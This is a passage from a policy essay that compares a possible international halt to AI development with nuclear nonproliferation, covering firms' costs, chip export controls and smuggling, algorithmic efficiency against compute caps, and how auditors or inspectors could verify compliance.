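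This contrast is real but overstated. Nuclear hedging gives a state some leverage without a bomb, and Dalton's argument about vulnerability implies that a first bomb may not make its owner safe. Continuous value also makes stopping less painful in one respect, because a country whose AI is three months behind still has most of the benefits of the best AI, but it has no bomb until it finishes one.

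Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might be a binary prize if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Many supporters of a halt want above all to prevent superintelligence, so if it would be a decisive prize, the temptation to break a halt would be greatest for the technology they most want to stop. The prize would be worth much less if, as Carlsmith argues, superintelligence would endanger its owner.

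### What stopping would cost

A middle power that ended a bomb program could keep its civilian reactors. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel for civilian reactors and agree not to enrich uranium. A state that ended its program lost a possible deterrent, some prestige and the money it had already spent, but it saved the cost of finishing the weapon without harming its electricity supply.

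A halt to AI development would also let people keep using existing models and developers keep selling them. This considerably weakens the economic objection, but how much depends on who else stops.

| Who stops | What they keep | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| A middle power with a bomb program | Civilian reactors, and in some cases a protector | A weapon they have not yet built |
| One AI firm | Sales of existing models, until competitors overtake them | Their lead and most of their expected growth |
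| Every firm in one country | Existing AI | Future gains, and any lead over other countries |
| Every firm everywhere | Existing AI and roughly their present rank | Future gains |

Anthropic's figures give an idea of what halting development could cost a firm. If it alone stopped developing new models while open-weight developers were about three months behind, it would take in roughly $20 billion at its October rate before they caught up. After that, customers could download an equally good model and would have much less reason to pay Anthropic.

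If every developer stopped, Anthropic's sales might hold up, but it has signed contracts on the assumption that they would grow. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, of which the company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. At the October rate, its sales over that period would total about $338 billion, leaving a shortfall of about $114 billion before wages and other costs.

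Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion before it sold shares, and says 70% of its $630 billion in main infrastructure contracts cannot be cancelled. Anthropic might survive a halt by selling existing models to more customers or by passing on spare capacity, but its shareholders would still lose heavily. On its first day of trading, the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, more than 21 times its run rate, which makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. Those investors would have good reason to lobby against a halt, whereas governments that ended bomb programs did not have to deal with shareholders.

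A short interruption costs much less. Anthropic's run rate rose by $18 billion between May and the end of July, even though the company had to withdraw its two newest models in June. This is only weak evidence about a long halt, which would also remove the prospect of better models.

### Where to draw the line

A middle power could keep its reactors because governments had separated peaceful nuclear work from military work. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI work cannot be separated this way. A reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel, and they see no peaceful purpose in making either. But an AI system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

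Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, writes in the essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear line was never so clear, and that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where it lay. Governments drew the line through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, still allowed West Germany to extract plutonium, which Klyman and Piliero treat as a step toward a bomb.

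Governments could negotiate a line for AI too. A halt would only require them to separate existing models from more capable ones, not peaceful systems from military ones. They might limit the compute a developer may use in training, or set a maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities. The economic difficulty would remain, because a limit on AI capability would forbid valuable future products wherever governments set it, while the nuclear line left most of the commercial value on the permitted side.

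### American nuclear power

A country may stop developing a technology even when it expects the technology to be valuable. In the 1970s, many Americans expected nuclear power to be the energy source of the future, but no reactor begun after 1978 entered service in the United States until 2023. Tighter rules from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, helped make new reactors too expensive. Slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged utilities. Existing reactors kept running, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The slowdown in reactor construction did not require a police state, which some opponents of a long AI halt think such a halt would need.

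The American nuclear case is good evidence that a democracy can forgo a commercially promising technology for decades, but weaker evidence that it can forgo one that already makes money. A reactor earns nothing until it produces electricity, so nuclear power went through the long period without income that Maas lists among the conditions for restraint, and regulators could ruin a project by delaying it. An AI company, by contrast, can sell its current model while it waits for permission to build the next. France and later China kept building reactors, so the American case is a precedent for a national halt but not a global one.

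Policymakers may also doubt that AI will bring the gains its developers promise. They cannot know what future models will earn, and promoters of many earlier technologies made similar promises. Recent results give them some reason for doubt. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped. Landymore relays reports attributing this to the disappointing debut of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. Anthropic also warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

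Still, this argument was stronger when nearly all of AI's value was still in the future. A government that dismissed the industry's promises at the end of 2025 would have seen Anthropic's revenue run rate rise ninefold in the next ten months. Doubt can also weaken the case for a halt, because a government that distrusts forecasts about AI may discount the warnings along with the promises.

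## Controlling chips compared with controlling nuclear material

Even if the American and Chinese governments both wanted a halt, they would need a way to stop firms and countries that disagreed. Nuclear controls work by restricting fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb requires. AI development has one comparable input, compute, which comes from specialized chips. Governments can control chips to some extent, but developers keep needing fewer of them to get a given result, while a bomb always needs kilograms of fissile material.

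### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

A chokepoint is an essential input with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Uranium ore is too common to be one, but natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope useful in weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A state that wants a bomb must either concentrate this isotope in an enrichment plant or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which is called reprocessing. Klyman and Piliero point out that few states have been able to do either on an industrial scale.

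The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, according to a copy of the agency's table held by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

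Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these amounts exceed the minimum for a weapon because they allow for manufacturing losses, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to cut both IAEA figures by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235. Skilled designers therefore need less material than beginners, but there is a physical minimum. Moore adds that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, which the underfunded agency would struggle to afford.

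### Supplier controls after 1974

India's nuclear test in 1974 alarmed the countries that exported nuclear technology. A year later, the CIA listed ten more countries that might build a bomb. As Robichaud recounts, exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that detect diversion to weapons. They also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines that governments then wrote into their own laws. Under later guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), suppliers should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or in breach of it.

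These controls made a bomb program slower and more expensive, though not impossible, and gave other governments more time to discover it. A government that already doubted whether it needed the bomb had more reason to stop. Robichaud thinks the controls worked surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb.

Inspections had a serious gap, however, because a basic safeguards agreement lets each country declare which materials and facilities inspectors may examine. In the 1990s, the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It then created the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access, but only in states that accept it. About 140 had done so by 2023.

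### The case for and against controlling compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which people can copy. Outsiders can detect large data centers, suppliers can withhold chips, and regulators can count them. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. The American company Nvidia dominates their design, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Hatz describes several proposals that treat this supply chain as the counterpart of fissile material. One of them, "Chips for Peace", would restrict chips to countries that join a common system of safety rules and shared benefits.

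Horowitz and Kahn agree that the supply chain is concentrated but still consider it a weak chokepoint. Smugglers have taken advanced Nvidia chips to China despite tight controls. Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good chips, and export controls give them more reason to try. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They think chip controls can delay competitors but cannot permanently keep the technology from them.

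### Export controls and Chinese chips in 2026

The evidence on smuggling supports Horowitz and Kahn. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting time on chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

The US Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, but exempts some American-owned buyers.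 Enforcement remains doubtful. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

China has been slower to develop substitutes. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Huawei is limited partly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei cannot meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips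 supply*.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how many chips could fit in a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centers. The estimate is based on the site's power capacity, which Cottier and Bye estimated from satellite images of the cooling equipment. They found that the site could hold the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

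This gap depends partly on American policy, since a chokepoint works only while those who control it are willing to give up sales. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

A shortage of chips has not kept Chinese models far behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in compute at nine to one, yet the best Chinese open-weight model trails the best closed models by only months. Controlling chips has given the United States much less control over Chinese AI capabilities than the nuclear comparison would suggest.

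The smuggling figures are less discouraging for a halt that both governments support, because they come from one-sided controls, under which Beijing has good reason to welcome smuggled chips. If China joined a halt, its own police and customs officers could also look for them.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶/6ᵗ after *t* years.

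The table below converts this into chips, assuming that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a developer gets 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the Horinger site would need about 36 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

| Years from now | Operations for the same result | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 36 days | IAEA figure for uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 81,000 | 25 kg |
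| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 13,500 | 25 kg |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,250 | 25 kg |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 375 | 25 kg |

A satellite can reveal a campus with 81,000 chips, but 375 would fit in one room of an ordinary data center. A fixed cap on computation would also allow models to keep getting stronger. After three years, a developer who stayed at 10²⁶ operations would get a result that takes 2.2 × 10²⁸ today. Bomb designers have also learned to use less material, but even if the IAEA's figures for the material a bomb needs are eight times too high, AI developers would match that eightfold saving in about 14 months.

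Some leading models already fall below this level. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing an article by Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance marks. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has proposed that regulators use 10²⁵ for large developers. Progress at a sixfold yearly rate would cancel out that tenfold cut in about 15 months.

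The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure referred only to "most" models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that the important threshold is the amount of compute at which dangerous abilities appear. Nesov guessed that a model as capable as Claude Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ operations even with this year's better methods. If so, a limit on compute could still work now, but it would have to fall as algorithms improved.

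The sixfold rate may also overstate what a small secret project could do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many algorithmic improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs, and become useful only in large ones. A developer with 375 chips might therefore benefit much less from the new methods than the table implies.

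Supporters of a halt can reply that algorithms would improve more slowly during a long one, because the money and talent that companies now put into them would move to other industries. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same result would still need about 10,000 chips after three years, which would be much harder to hide. This is a good reply, but progress might not slow that much. Companies that could sell only their existing models would still profit from running them more cheaply, and some of the research on how to do that would also help with training. McCandlish also expects AI to speed up work on algorithms. A halt that did not restrict research on algorithms would probably not last long.

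Regulators have no simpler quantity to limit instead. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses and still scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, because later training improved them. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to put more effort into later training. Anthropic would rather measure what finished models can do and how much of the work of developing their successors AI does.

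### Warheads and released models

A state that gives up nuclear weapons can dismantle its warheads and let inspectors account for the uranium, as South Africa did, but once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can find and delete every copy. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further on dangerous data, whereas reactors, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice crossing a border.

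The ability to recall what already exists matters less for a halt than for disarmament, because a halt would leave existing models in use. But violations of a halt would be much harder to repair. Inspectors who find a secret enrichment plant can still seal it and seize the uranium, but they can't retrieve a forbidden model once it has been released. Knowledge of how to build a bomb is just as hard to erase, but it is useless without fissile material. Someone with a downloaded model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than were needed to train it.

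### How inspectors could check a halt

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is more hopeful. Baker reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that, if governments prepared, they could make AI rules about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones. They would need affordable ways to check what chips had been doing without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system that they could quickly extend. Baker was considering AI development that relies on thousands of specialized chips, a condition that fails in the third year of the table above.

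*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If training became six times more efficient each year, a run at that limit could match a current run of 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half years, so the treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. These restrictions are probably necessary, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can tell what a researcher is working on. Scher and colleagues concede that new methods could weaken the treaty and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

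Auditors inside companies could monitor research as well as chips. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that a deal with China would not need futuristic technology to prevent cheating, because both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would be quicker than inventing tamper-proof chips, but it would cover only the companies the auditors knew about, much as basic IAEA safeguards cover only declared facilities.

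Larsen and Dean (2026) make a more detailed proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would regularly report how they use their compute, an independent auditor would check the reports, and the share used to make models more capable would fall. They estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They consider this too little on its own and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

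Dean and Larsen accept in their full version that determined cheating could defeat their basic method, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's compute, a developer with a site as large as Colossus 2 could hide the equivalent of about 68,000 H100s. Under the table's assumptions, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. An audit with this margin of error could confirm that a company had slowed down, but not that it had stopped.

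Some companies are willing to admit outsiders. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar access as a principle for legislation. But Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

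Auditors would then have to work in both countries, where they could learn valuable secrets. Hatz cites research on nuclear safety cooperation which found that sharing complex technology required a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. European inspectors eased a similar fear in West Germany, but it is unclear whom the United States and China would both trust inside their AI companies.
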